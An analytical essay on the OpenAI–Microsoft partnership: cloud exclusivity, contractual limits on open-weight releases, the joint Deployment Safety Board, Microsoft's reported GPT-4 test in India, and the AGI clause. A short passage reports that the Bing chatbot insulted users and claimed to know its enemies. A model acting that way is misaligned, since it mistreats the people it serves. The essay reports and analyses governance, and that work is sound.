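The newest models may be following the same pattern. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) said that AWS developers could build with "Astra and our other frontier models", but did not specify which version of Astra. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Cyber, a model for security work, as "coming soon" to Bedrock, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

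### What OpenAI now sells on rival clouds

AWS offers most of OpenAI's products. By November 2026 Bedrock had the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Codex. Companies could also buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, through AWS's marketplace. Bedrock Managed Agents, which keeps track of an agent's work across long tasks, was in public preview. It does much of what OpenAI and Amazon promised in February that the Stateful Runtime Environment would do.

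The December announcement added models for finding security flaws. Newsroom America reported that JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models on Bedrock to attack its own systems and find weaknesses. OpenAI said that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, but gave no figures.

Google's offer began on a much smaller scale, with an invitation-only test of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in which participants could not use the models in live products (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview*, 2026). The companies planned a full release within weeks. Fried's *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models and Codex were coming to Google's model catalogue, and that customers could pay for them with money they had already committed to Google. This put OpenAI on all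 three of the big US clouds.

Frontier may be an exception, because OpenAI promised in February that AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute it. If that promise still stands, OpenAI cannot let Google sell Frontier, even though Microsoft dropped its own objection two months later.

### Does it matter who hosts the API?

There is a good case that hosting exclusivity is a commercial detail, because it determines which cloud company earns money from the computing and leaves the lab to decide who may use the model. A developer whose software ran on AWS could always open an account with OpenAI and send requests over the internet at OpenAI's normal price. Microsoft would have no say in whether OpenAI accepted the application. Azure's priority has not delayed OpenAI's own launches either. On this view, Microsoft's exclusivity lost Amazon some sales but had very little effect on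 developers.

This is persuasive for a small start-up, but less so for a bank or a hospital. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where they already kept their applications and data. Garman had a commercial interest in saying so, but Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that many of Google's customers also want OpenAI's models without having to move their data. Being able to apply for an API on another cloud does not help an organisation that may not send patients' notes outside its own. The national security exemption supports this, because the companies had to change the contract to let one group of customers use the API on other clouds.

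The host also decides where it will process data and what to charge for keeping it there. Microsoft's basic price for GPT-6.2 Astra is $8 per million input tokens, rising to $8.80 if processing must stay in the United States and $9.60 if it must stay in the European Union. With an exclusive host, a hospital that had to keep its data in Europe could not get the model from another cloud if it found the price too high or the service unsuitable.

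Microsoft had power over whole groups of customers, such as organisations tied to another cloud, and over companies that wanted to resell the API, but it could not pick OpenAI's customers one by one. The Amazon dispute showed how far its power over resellers went. OpenAI had already signed and announced a deal, but it still had to settle with Microsoft before it could put an ordinary API on AWS. This is a serious loss of control for a lab that wants to decide who may offer its model, even if individual developers never notice it.

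Ending exclusivity makes a lab's terms harder to enforce, because the lab has to work through more companies. OpenAI originally argued for an API because it could cut off anyone who misused the model. On Bedrock, OpenAI says, Amazon processes all the customer data. Unless their contract lets OpenAI see enough of that data, it has to rely on Amazon to notice misuse.

For some sensitive models, customers must pass a separate check before the cloud host's own. US government customers who want GPT-5.6 Cyber on AWS must enrol and be approved before they can request access through AWS, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026). If OpenAI runs that approval process, it has kept its say over who gets the model on a cloud it does not own. However, OpenAI would still need Amazon's help to learn what customers do after they are approved.

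## Publishing research and releasing weights

Microsoft and OpenAI could settle their dispute over Amazon because OpenAI had not yet done anything irreversible. It could still have delayed the new service, moved part of it to Azure or cancelled it. If OpenAI had instead published the weights of its best model, no settlement could have undone the release.

### Why a licensee fears publication more than an API

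OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API partly because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, but releasing weights is just as irreversible for a licensee that has invested in the model.

Suppose Microsoft has paid for the exclusive right to build on a model, and OpenAI then publishes the weights on terms that allow commercial use. Amazon can download them that evening and sell access to the model a week later without paying OpenAI. Microsoft can sue for breach of contract and may win damages, but a court cannot restore its exclusivity.

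In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models under the name gpt-oss, and Amazon offered both on Bedrock the same day. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure for almost nine more months, but Amazon didn't need it because it could run these models itself.

Publishing a research paper gives away less than releasing weights. Readers learn how the lab trained the model, but they still have to collect the data, pay for the computers and get the method to work. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and Microsoft still licensed the model four months later.

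The competitors Microsoft worries about, however, can afford the computers needed to use published methods. In June 2019, Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models, according to GeekWire. Catching up with Google was one of his reasons for investing in OpenAI. If OpenAI had published its best methods, Google would have received for free some of what Microsoft was paying for.

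The damage also depends on how old the published material is. A model two generations old earns a licensee little, so the licensee loses little if the lab publishes it. The lab and its licensee therefore have room to bargain over which models the lab may publish.

### The 2019 ban on open release

The best public evidence of what OpenAI promised Microsoft comes from Musk's lawsuit. On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that most of the case could go to trial. Her ruling, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, summarises the companies' contracts. She described the facts in it as undisputed unless otherwise noted.

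When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the companies also signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. According to the judge, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for one year, "during which the model could not be open source". So OpenAI had accepted an express, though narrow, ban on open release more than a year before the announcement of the GPT-3 licence.

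The judge did not name the model. It is unlikely to have been GPT-2, because OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, when the agreement was already in force. GPT-3 is much more likely, because Microsoft announced that it had licensed that model exclusively. If it was GPT-3, Greg Brockman's remark that OpenAI could license its technology but did not have to can only have been true of later models.

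It would also change how the API launch looks. The reasons OpenAI gave in June 2020 for not publishing GPT-3 may all have been sincere, and it might have made the same choice without Microsoft. But it had already promised Microsoft that one model would stay closed for a year. Altman could fairly say in October 2020 that OpenAI had not wanted to publish GPT-3's weights, but if GPT-3 was the model in the contract, OpenAI had not been free to publish them even before the licence that September.

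If the one-year ban began when Microsoft announced the licence, it should have ended in September 2021, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights then. OpenAI may no longer have wanted to, or the companies may already have replaced the ban with a new one when they amended the agreement in March 2021.

### The reported veto of 2021

Some news reports say the 2021 agreement gave Microsoft a veto over open-sourcing OpenAI's technology, and trace the claim to a footnote in a court filing of January 2026. That footnote is not in the judge's ruling, and none of the ruling's 26 footnotes mentions a veto. On the 2021 amendment, the judge wrote only that Microsoft would build more supercomputing capacity for OpenAI and that the amendment would "expand Microsoft's rights to commercialize resulting intellectual property".

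The footnote may well be in another of the case's many documents. A footnote that quotes the contract would be strong evidence, but if a party's lawyers describe the contract in their own words, the other side might dispute their description. Until someone produces the wording, the veto is reported but not established as a term of the contract.

The report is believable, though. Microsoft had already obtained one ban on open release in 2019, and in 2021 it was agreeing to invest up to $2 billion more. GeekWire found an email from that February in which Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them commercially successful. A lab that willing to concede terms might easily have given up a publishing right it was not planning to use.

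OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that it was "now able" to release some open-weight models points the same way.

In September 2022, eighteen months after the amendment, OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, under a licence that allows commercial use. Either Microsoft agreed to this or its rights did not cover a speech model. The release is evidence against a complete ban on publishing models, unless Microsoft waived the ban. It does not rule out a veto, since Microsoft could have chosen not to use it.

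Microsoft certainly had a different power that could be confused with the reported veto. According to an OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The examples in GeekWire's account are changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution, none of which is much like publishing a model.

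Nadella testified that Microsoft had a right to take part in major decisions affecting how it commercialised the technology. That right would surely cover a decision to publish the weights of a model Microsoft was selling, but it is weaker than a right to block publication.

Between 2021 and 2025, OpenAI most likely needed Microsoft's agreement to publish the language models that Microsoft was selling. The evidence that Microsoft could veto everything OpenAI might open-source is much weaker.

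### The permission of October 2025

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI may release open-weight models that meet "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not explain the phrase when they announced the deal, and it is unclear whether the criteria set a minimum or a maximum level of capability.

The criteria probably set a ceiling, so OpenAI could publish a model that falls short of what Microsoft sells, but not one that customers would use in its place. The words could instead describe a minimum level of capability, since to "meet" a criterion usually means to reach it. But it would be strange for Microsoft to insist on a minimum, because a better free model would compete more strongly with what it sells.

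A ceiling could also have a safety purpose. For example, the companies might have agreed that OpenAI would not publish a model able to help someone build a weapon, since nobody could withdraw it afterwards. The word "capability" fits either purpose, but the two ceilings would restrict OpenAI differently. A safety ceiling would let OpenAI publish an excellent model for translating legal documents that is useless to a criminal, while a commercial ceiling might not.

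The permission's value also depends on whether the ceiling moves. If it is fixed at the level of a good 2025 model, OpenAI will soon be able to publish only models that nobody wants. If it is set some distance behind OpenAI's best model, it will rise as OpenAI improves, and the permission will keep its value.

The same announcement does not specify who decides whether a model meets the capability criteria, although it does say that an independent expert panel will verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. If OpenAI applies the criteria itself, it has regained most of its freedom to publish weights. If Microsoft applies them, OpenAI still needs Microsoft's consent, and the new term mainly changes the grounds on which Microsoft may refuse.

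An objective test would leave less to argue about. For instance, the companies could choose a set of public benchmarks and let OpenAI publish any model that scores below an agreed figure. OpenAI would know in advance what it could release, and Microsoft could object only if it showed that a model had exceeded the figure.

### Why gpt-oss came first

OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, before it signed a preliminary memorandum with Microsoft, which GeekWire dates to 11 September. It therefore cannot have relied on the companies' October agreement to release them, although it announced that month that it was now able to publish open-weight models.

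The simplest explanation is that Microsoft gave permission for gpt-oss alone. Microsoft offered the models on Azure and in Windows the day OpenAI released them, so it must have known about them beforehand and is very unlikely to have objected. If so, the October term gave OpenAI standing permission, where before it had to ask about each model. That would benefit OpenAI, because a lab that has to ask each time may be refused when it wants to release a better model.

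The old contract may instead have covered only the models that OpenAI sold, or only those above some level of capability. OpenAI would then not have needed consent to release gpt-oss, though the phrase "now able" would be a little misleading. Or the companies may have agreed on this informally during the summer, while renegotiating everything else, and written it down in October.

OpenAI published two more models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, on 29 October, the day after the companies announced the agreement. It adapted them from gpt-oss to sort text according to rules that the user supplies, such as a website's ban on insults. Their release is consistent with the new permission but barely tests it, because anyone could already download the original gpt-oss models. Releasing an open-weight model close to the best that OpenAI sells would be a better test.

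### Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods

The October 2025 agreement treated a model's weights separately from the methods a lab needs to build the next model. It defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and Microsoft's rights to it would end after 2030 or at AGI. The definition excluded model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology. Microsoft kept its rights to those as well.

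The definition confused Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, who asked in his notes on the deal whether it meant Microsoft had rights to both kinds of property on different terms. That is the natural reading, and under it the rights to methods expire at least two years before the rights to commercial models.

OpenAI and Microsoft also counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, so the definition covers a model that OpenAI builds only for its own researchers but not the weights of a model it sells. OpenAI's plans for a model therefore help determine how long Microsoft's rights to it last.

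The AGI deadline depended on the parties knowing when AGI had arrived, a weakness that Simon Willison, a software developer, has pointed out in OpenAI and Microsoft's arrangements more generally. If the removal of the AGI clause in April 2026 also applies to research IP, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods presumably run to the end of 2030, whether or not OpenAI achieves AGI.

Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's methods does not limit what OpenAI may publish, because a right to use a method does not include a right to keep it from others. Suppose OpenAI's researchers find a way to train a model at half the usual cost. Microsoft's engineers may learn the method and use it, but to stop the researchers from publishing it, Microsoft needs a further right, such as a promise by OpenAI to keep the method secret or a right to review papers before publication. Drug companies often have such a review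 right over the university research they fund.

The companies did not mention such a right when they announced the October terms. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not mention one in her account of the earlier contracts either, although she did mention the ban on open-sourcing a model. The full contracts may still contain such a right.

Until April 2026, Microsoft's rights were "exclusive", and Microsoft could have argued that this word barred OpenAI from publishing the secret methods it had licensed. It might have said that a secret method loses its value as a licensed asset once the lab publishes it. OpenAI could have answered that research IP covers only confidential methods, so a method stops being research IP when OpenAI publishes it.

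OpenAI would have had the stronger argument. The companies set an express condition on open-weight models, which suggests they knew how to restrict publication when they wanted to. The licence has been non-exclusive since April, so Microsoft's argument has lost most of its force.

Microsoft's access may have slightly reduced what OpenAI lost by publishing. A lab that publishes a method gives up its lead over every competitor, but Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's methods. This mattered little compared with the loss of OpenAI's lead over Google and Anthropic, which would have learned the method for the first time.

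### Did Microsoft make OpenAI less open?

OpenAI's founders said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", according to FindLaw. The University of Western Australia explains that Musk took this to mean others could freely use its models, code and research. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Microsoft's $13 billion had enabled Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves while failing to open-source the technology. Because Musk had sued too late, the trial did not establish whether Microsoft's money had led OpenAI to keep its technology closed.

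If it had, OpenAI should have become less open after each deal. The dates do not show this.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Timing relative to Microsoft's deals |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Withheld the full GPT-2 | Five months before the first investment |
| November 2019 | Published the full GPT-2 | Four months after the first investment |
| May–June 2020 | Published a paper on GPT-3, but offered the model only through an API | At least three months before the announced licence |
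| September 2022 | Published Whisper's weights | Eighteen months after the 2021 deal |
| March 2023 | Released GPT-4 without publishing its weights, size or training method | Seven weeks after the $10 billion investment |
| August 2025 | Published the gpt-oss weights | Twelve weeks before the October agreement |
| October 2025 | Published the gpt-oss-safeguard weights | One day after the October agreement |

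GPT-2 is the clearest exception to Musk's account, since OpenAI held it back before Microsoft invested and published it afterwards. GPT-4 fits the account much better. OpenAI released it within two months of Microsoft's largest investment and disclosed less about it than about any earlier GPT model.

But a deal can begin to matter before it is announced. Microsoft and OpenAI had been negotiating the 2023 investment since the previous summer, according to GeekWire, and they kept the 2021 deal quiet for almost two years. GPT-3 is the best example. The judge's ruling shows that a ban on opening one model had been in force since 2019, but the API launched before the licence was announced in September 2020, so the public dates suggest that OpenAI closed the model first and licensed it afterwards.

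Other evidence is harder to explain away because it predates Microsoft's involvement. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's founding, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk about becoming "less open", and Musk replied "Yup". Microsoft was not yet a supplier, and its first investment was more than three years away. The exchange followed an email in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, questioned whether open-sourcing AI would make it safe. It is among the trial exhibits summarised on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The email's date stands even though OpenAI's lawyers introduced it, evidently because they thought it helped their side.

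In March 2018, Kevin Scott of Microsoft, which later became OpenAI's licensee, wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had paid for an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft had not asked for a closed company at that point, but Scott thought OpenAI was already planning one, and he seemed uneasy about it.

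OpenAI has given safety and competition as its reasons for withholding models and research details. It said it withheld GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such models. In his 2024 complaint, which appears in HackerNoon's *openai sued by elon musk for violating non profit charter*, Musk alleged that OpenAI had published its early findings because they had "little commercial value", and began restricting access to the technology once it became valuable.

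Musk's version could be right even if no clause favours Microsoft, because a lab with a valuable model and strong competitors already has enough reason to be secretive. Google, for example, doesn't need a licensee to pay for its computers, but it still keeps the weights of its Gemini models private.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods because of competition or because of Microsoft, its licensee. Google competed with both companies, so both gained by keeping the methods from it. When OpenAI cited the competitive landscape, it may have meant its own sales, Microsoft's investment or both. An email showing that Microsoft refused OpenAI's request to publish a model would be far better evidence of Microsoft's control than any list of dates.

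The contracts probably mattered most by limiting OpenAI's ability to change its mind. OpenAI had its own reasons to close its best models, so for much of the time Microsoft would have had little to forbid. But a lab that has given up the right to publish cannot easily return to openness when its reasons change. OpenAI had found this by 2025, when it wanted to publish language models again.

Even without an exclusive licence, Microsoft has reasons to prefer that OpenAI keep its models closed, because it still takes a share of OpenAI's revenue and owns part of the company. If OpenAI published the weights of a model as good as the ones it sells, Microsoft would lose money whether or not it had a contractual right to object.

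## Holding back a model that the licensee can already run

Microsoft benefits from OpenAI withholding its best models from the public only if Microsoft still gets them. If OpenAI decides that a model is too dangerous to sell, but Microsoft already has the weights and the right to use them, Microsoft can still build the model into its own products. People can then use the model through Microsoft, even though OpenAI has kept it out of ChatGPT.

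### Delaying a launch and withdrawing a model

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model will explain, step by step, how to break into a hospital's computers. OpenAI's options depend on who already has the model.

If neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has launched a model, OpenAI can postpone its own launch without asking anyone. None of the terms the companies have announced since 2019 sets a deadline for releasing a model.

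Delaying Microsoft's launch is harder. OpenAI could refuse to hand over the weights, though that might breach the licence. Once Microsoft has them, OpenAI can delay the launch only if Microsoft agrees or the contract lets OpenAI block it. Keeping a model in-house may not prevent Microsoft from getting it, because the research rights OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 cover models intended only for internal use. The companies did not say whether Microsoft may sell such a model or only study it.

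Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder still. OpenAI can remove it from ChatGPT and from its own API, but a clinic whose booking software runs on Microsoft's copy won't notice unless Microsoft withdraws it too. Microsoft might well hesitate, because its customers' software would stop working.

In April 2024 Microsoft took down WizardLM-2 because researchers in Beijing had published it without the safety tests that Microsoft requires, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Microsoft was enforcing its own policy, not another company's.

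### The joint safety board

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board, which could in principle have dealt with a disagreement over a launch. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds and that a model crossing one triggered a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". The board's remit therefore covered OpenAI's own launches as well as Microsoft's later use of the models.

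For each review, the companies' teams prepared a file on the model's risks and what they had done to reduce them. Some of the evidence came from adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, which can have safeguards that the bare model lacks, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers.

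Microsoft did not name the board's members or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed, so it is hard to say how much power the board had. If each company had half the votes and a launch needed a majority, either company could block the other's launches. OpenAI would then have gained some control over its licensee by giving up some control over its own releases. If the board only gave advice, neither company could use it to block a launch.

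Most of the public evidence about the safety board's decisions comes from people who accused Altman of misleading them. In winter 2022 he told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

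Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a similar complaint in a recorded deposition that jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched in May 2026. She said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

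Toner's discovery is the better evidence that the board had some power. If the board had approved one of the three enhancements, it had either refused the other two or not yet decided on them. Altman would also have had little reason to exaggerate the board's approval if nobody cared about it.

Murati's testimony suggests that a company could avoid the board altogether by deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. This was debatable for GPT-4 Turbo, because a new version of a model that the board has already reviewed may have no new capabilities. A company in a hurry to launch will be tempted to conclude that it has none.

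### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the most serious reported failure in a June 2024 *New York Times* story, which the NZ Herald republished. In his account, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released. Kokotajlo was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

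Kokotajlo had heard about the missing approval from other people, and Microsoft denied the story. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded to broader complaints from Kokotajlo and other former employees by saying the company was proud of its safety record. The statement the newspaper printed did not address the test in India.

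Later accounts support Kokotajlo. According to the summary of Hagey's book, Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews for *The New Yorker*, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* repeats their findings and adds that Microsoft first denied the test, then confirmed it. Companies rarely confirm false stories that embarrass them, so there is little reason to doubt that the test took place.

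Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake. In February 2023 Microsoft had said it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Shaw's colleagues could have told him about those tests and forgotten the GPT-4 test.

It is less clear what OpenAI knew at the time. If it advised against the test, somebody there must have known about the plan, yet Kokotajlo said the board found out only from reports of Bing's odd behaviour. Both accounts could be right if whoever gave the advice assumed Microsoft had followed it.

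Microsoft could run the test without OpenAI's help because OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft that summer. OpenAI therefore had no technical means of enforcing the board's rules. It had to rely on Microsoft to ask for approval, or on somebody noticing if Microsoft did not. By Kokotajlo's account, somebody did notice, but the board took no action. If that is right, better monitoring alone would not have helped, because OpenAI was also unwilling to confront Microsoft.

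### The launch of Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until the middle of March. For about five weeks, the public could use OpenAI's best model only through Microsoft.

OpenAI had reportedly urged Microsoft to move slowly, warning that it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and bizarre answers. Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could insult them and claim to know who its enemies were. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations and told Semafor that it was still testing the chatbot and collecting feedback to improve it.

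Microsoft later defended the launch more fully. It said its staff had tested GPT-4 extensively with OpenAI, then tested the chatbot, and had first released it as a limited preview to find problems before more people used it. But Semafor reported that testers had complained about the chatbot before the February launch, and that Microsoft had apparently missed some of those cases.

Microsoft may not have overruled OpenAI by going ahead with the launch, although it looks that way. Shaw said that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4. If the predecessor was also a joint body, OpenAI's representatives took part in approving a launch that OpenAI had reportedly warned against. Microsoft's safeguards may have satisfied those representatives, or the warning may have come from staff who could not speak for the company.

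Shaw's reference to a predecessor is puzzling because Microsoft had written eight months earlier that the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. The companies may have reorganised the board after the Bing launch and kept the procedures.

Regardless of who approved Bing Chat, its release shows that a lab achieves little by delaying only its own launch. OpenAI could use the extra weeks to improve the version of GPT-4 it would sell, but the public already had access to the model through Microsoft. The damage was mostly embarrassment, and Microsoft had its own good reasons to fix the chatbot quickly. That would be less reassuring if the model could do serious harm within a few days.

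### Whether the board still exists

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets. The *New York Times* story described it in 2024 as a joint effort of Microsoft and OpenAI. But two months earlier, a person familiar with the WizardLM-2 case had described a board of that name that belonged to Microsoft and had to approve any model before publication. By then the name may have referred to an internal Microsoft committee, or to two different bodies. The companies did not mention a joint board when they announced their new agreement in October 2025 or restated its terms in February 2026.

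Each company now has its own procedure. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The Safety and Security Committee, made up of OpenAI directors, oversees major releases. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its head, The Decoder reported that it could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns.

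Microsoft reviews every flagship model it adds to its Azure OpenAI service, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. It has also promised, in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

With separate procedures, each company can stop its own release of a model but not the other's. If Kolter's committee delays a model because it gives dangerous advice about chemicals, Microsoft's reviewers may decide that a good filter makes the same model safe enough to sell. They might be right, since the two companies put the model into different products, but OpenAI's delay would not have kept the model off the market.

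OpenAI could still say publicly that the model was unsafe. Microsoft would then have to explain to its customers, and perhaps to a court, why it was selling a model that the developer had refused to release. A public warning could do more to stop Microsoft than a vote on a joint board. OpenAI's reported warnings about India and Bing were private, which made them much easier to ignore.

OpenAI and Microsoft appear to coordinate their launches. When OpenAI began a gradual release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Microsoft limited its customers' access too. But both companies wanted to sell that model, so its launch doesn't show what would happen if Microsoft wanted to sell a model and OpenAI didn't.

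### The AGI clause

OpenAI's strongest right to keep a model from Microsoft was the AGI clause. Microsoft's original licence did not cover AGI, so OpenAI could in theory have built its most powerful system and never let Microsoft run it.

The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit at the Musk trial, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A comparison with Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) shows that this definition came almost word for word from the charter OpenAI had published a year earlier.

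In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman said in June 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for OpenAI's non-profit to govern. Microsoft could profit from everything OpenAI built before AGI, and the non-profit would then decide what to do with AGI itself.

The companies later changed both the test for AGI and what Microsoft would lose when OpenAI passed it.

| Period | How the companies would recognise AGI | What Microsoft would then lose |
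|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI declares that a system meets the definition | Rights to AGI |
| From 2023, as reported | A system is able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Rights to AGI |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to confidential methods |
| From April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing |

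The companies did not announce in 2019 who would declare AGI. But in October 2025 they said that a panel would "now" verify OpenAI's declaration, which implies that OpenAI could previously declare AGI on its own.

The Information reported the $100 billion test in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The sum was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive in profits. Under this test, Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had a system capable of earning enough to pay that sum in full.

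From October 2025, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models even after AGI, as Field explains in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI supply the model to Microsoft's competitors and sell it through any cloud, but it would no longer have let OpenAI withhold the model from Microsoft.

Microsoft's rights to these later models came "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what the guardrails were or who would judge whether they were appropriate. If OpenAI was the judge, it could hold a model back by deciding that no existing guardrail was good enough. If the decision was Microsoft's, it had promised little more than to be careful. The companies did not repeat the phrase when they described the licence in April 2026, so it is unclear whether the condition still applies.

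The October agreement also limited Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself. Any models it built this way before OpenAI had declared AGI would be "subject to compute thresholds", presumably a cap on the computing power Microsoft could use. The thresholds were far above what any company then used to train a leading model, so they would hardly have affected Microsoft's work in 2025, though they could have restrained it later if models kept growing.

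In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the procedure for recognising it had not changed. According to Willison and Field, they dropped both two months later. Willison inferred this from the companies' announcement that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

### Could anyone tell when AGI had arrived?

OpenAI could have used the original clause to hold back AGI only if people could tell when a system was AGI. The 2019 definition left important questions open, including whether physical work counted.

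Suppose desk work earns 60% of all wages, and a new system outperforms people at 70% of that work, measured by wages, but cannot do any physical job. It outperforms people at 42% of all work (0.7 × 0.6), so it is not AGI. If physical work doesn't count, the figure is 70%, and the system is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Microsoft had lost its rights.

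They might not agree on the test results either. A system could write better contracts than the average lawyer but worse ones than a specialist, and the definition did not specify which lawyer the system had to beat. The system also had to be "highly autonomous", and people may reasonably disagree about whether that describes one that works alone for a week but needs a manager to approve its payments.

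The $100 billion test was a poor measure of AGI. OpenAI could build a system that did most human work and still earn little from it if competitors sold equally capable systems very cheaply. A popular chatbot that was far from AGI might eventually earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it. Under the reported wording, a system also only had to be able to generate the profits, which left the companies to argue over a forecast.

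Neither test was a good measure of danger. A model that could help someone design a weapon might be unable to do most office jobs and might never make any money. A lab that wants to hold back dangerous models cannot rely on a clause that applies only to AGI, because it may need to hold one back long before it reaches AGI.

### Was the decision independent?

When OpenAI alone could declare AGI, it stood to gain from doing so, because a declaration would have freed it to take its best technology away from Microsoft and sell it to someone else. OpenAI's non-profit was supposed to put its mission above money, which is a reason to trust its judgement more than an ordinary company's. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and would very likely have contested a declaration.

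The expert panel was a sensible answer to that problem. It would have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI just to escape its obligations, and for Microsoft to dismiss an honest declaration. But much depended on who sat on the panel. The Decoder objected that the companies had not published its membership or criteria, and that those with the most at stake were in effect making the decision themselves.

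The panel's role was also limited to verifying a declaration that OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI stayed silent about AGI, nothing in the announced terms allowed the experts to begin an inquiry themselves. Microsoft would presumably have kept its existing rights while the panel considered a declaration, so a six-month review would have been a serious problem for a lab trying to hold back a dangerous system.

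The leaders of the two companies did not seem to give the milestone much weight. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing an agreement that depended on it. Nadella had already dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that they aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. Putting off the definition is reasonable in a research programme, but a contract needs to define a milestone before anyone's rights depend on it.

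### Could OpenAI afford to use the clause?

Even with a perfect definition and a trusted panel, OpenAI might not have dared to invoke the clause, because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2023, it would have taken its best technology away from the company whose computers it needed to run that technology.

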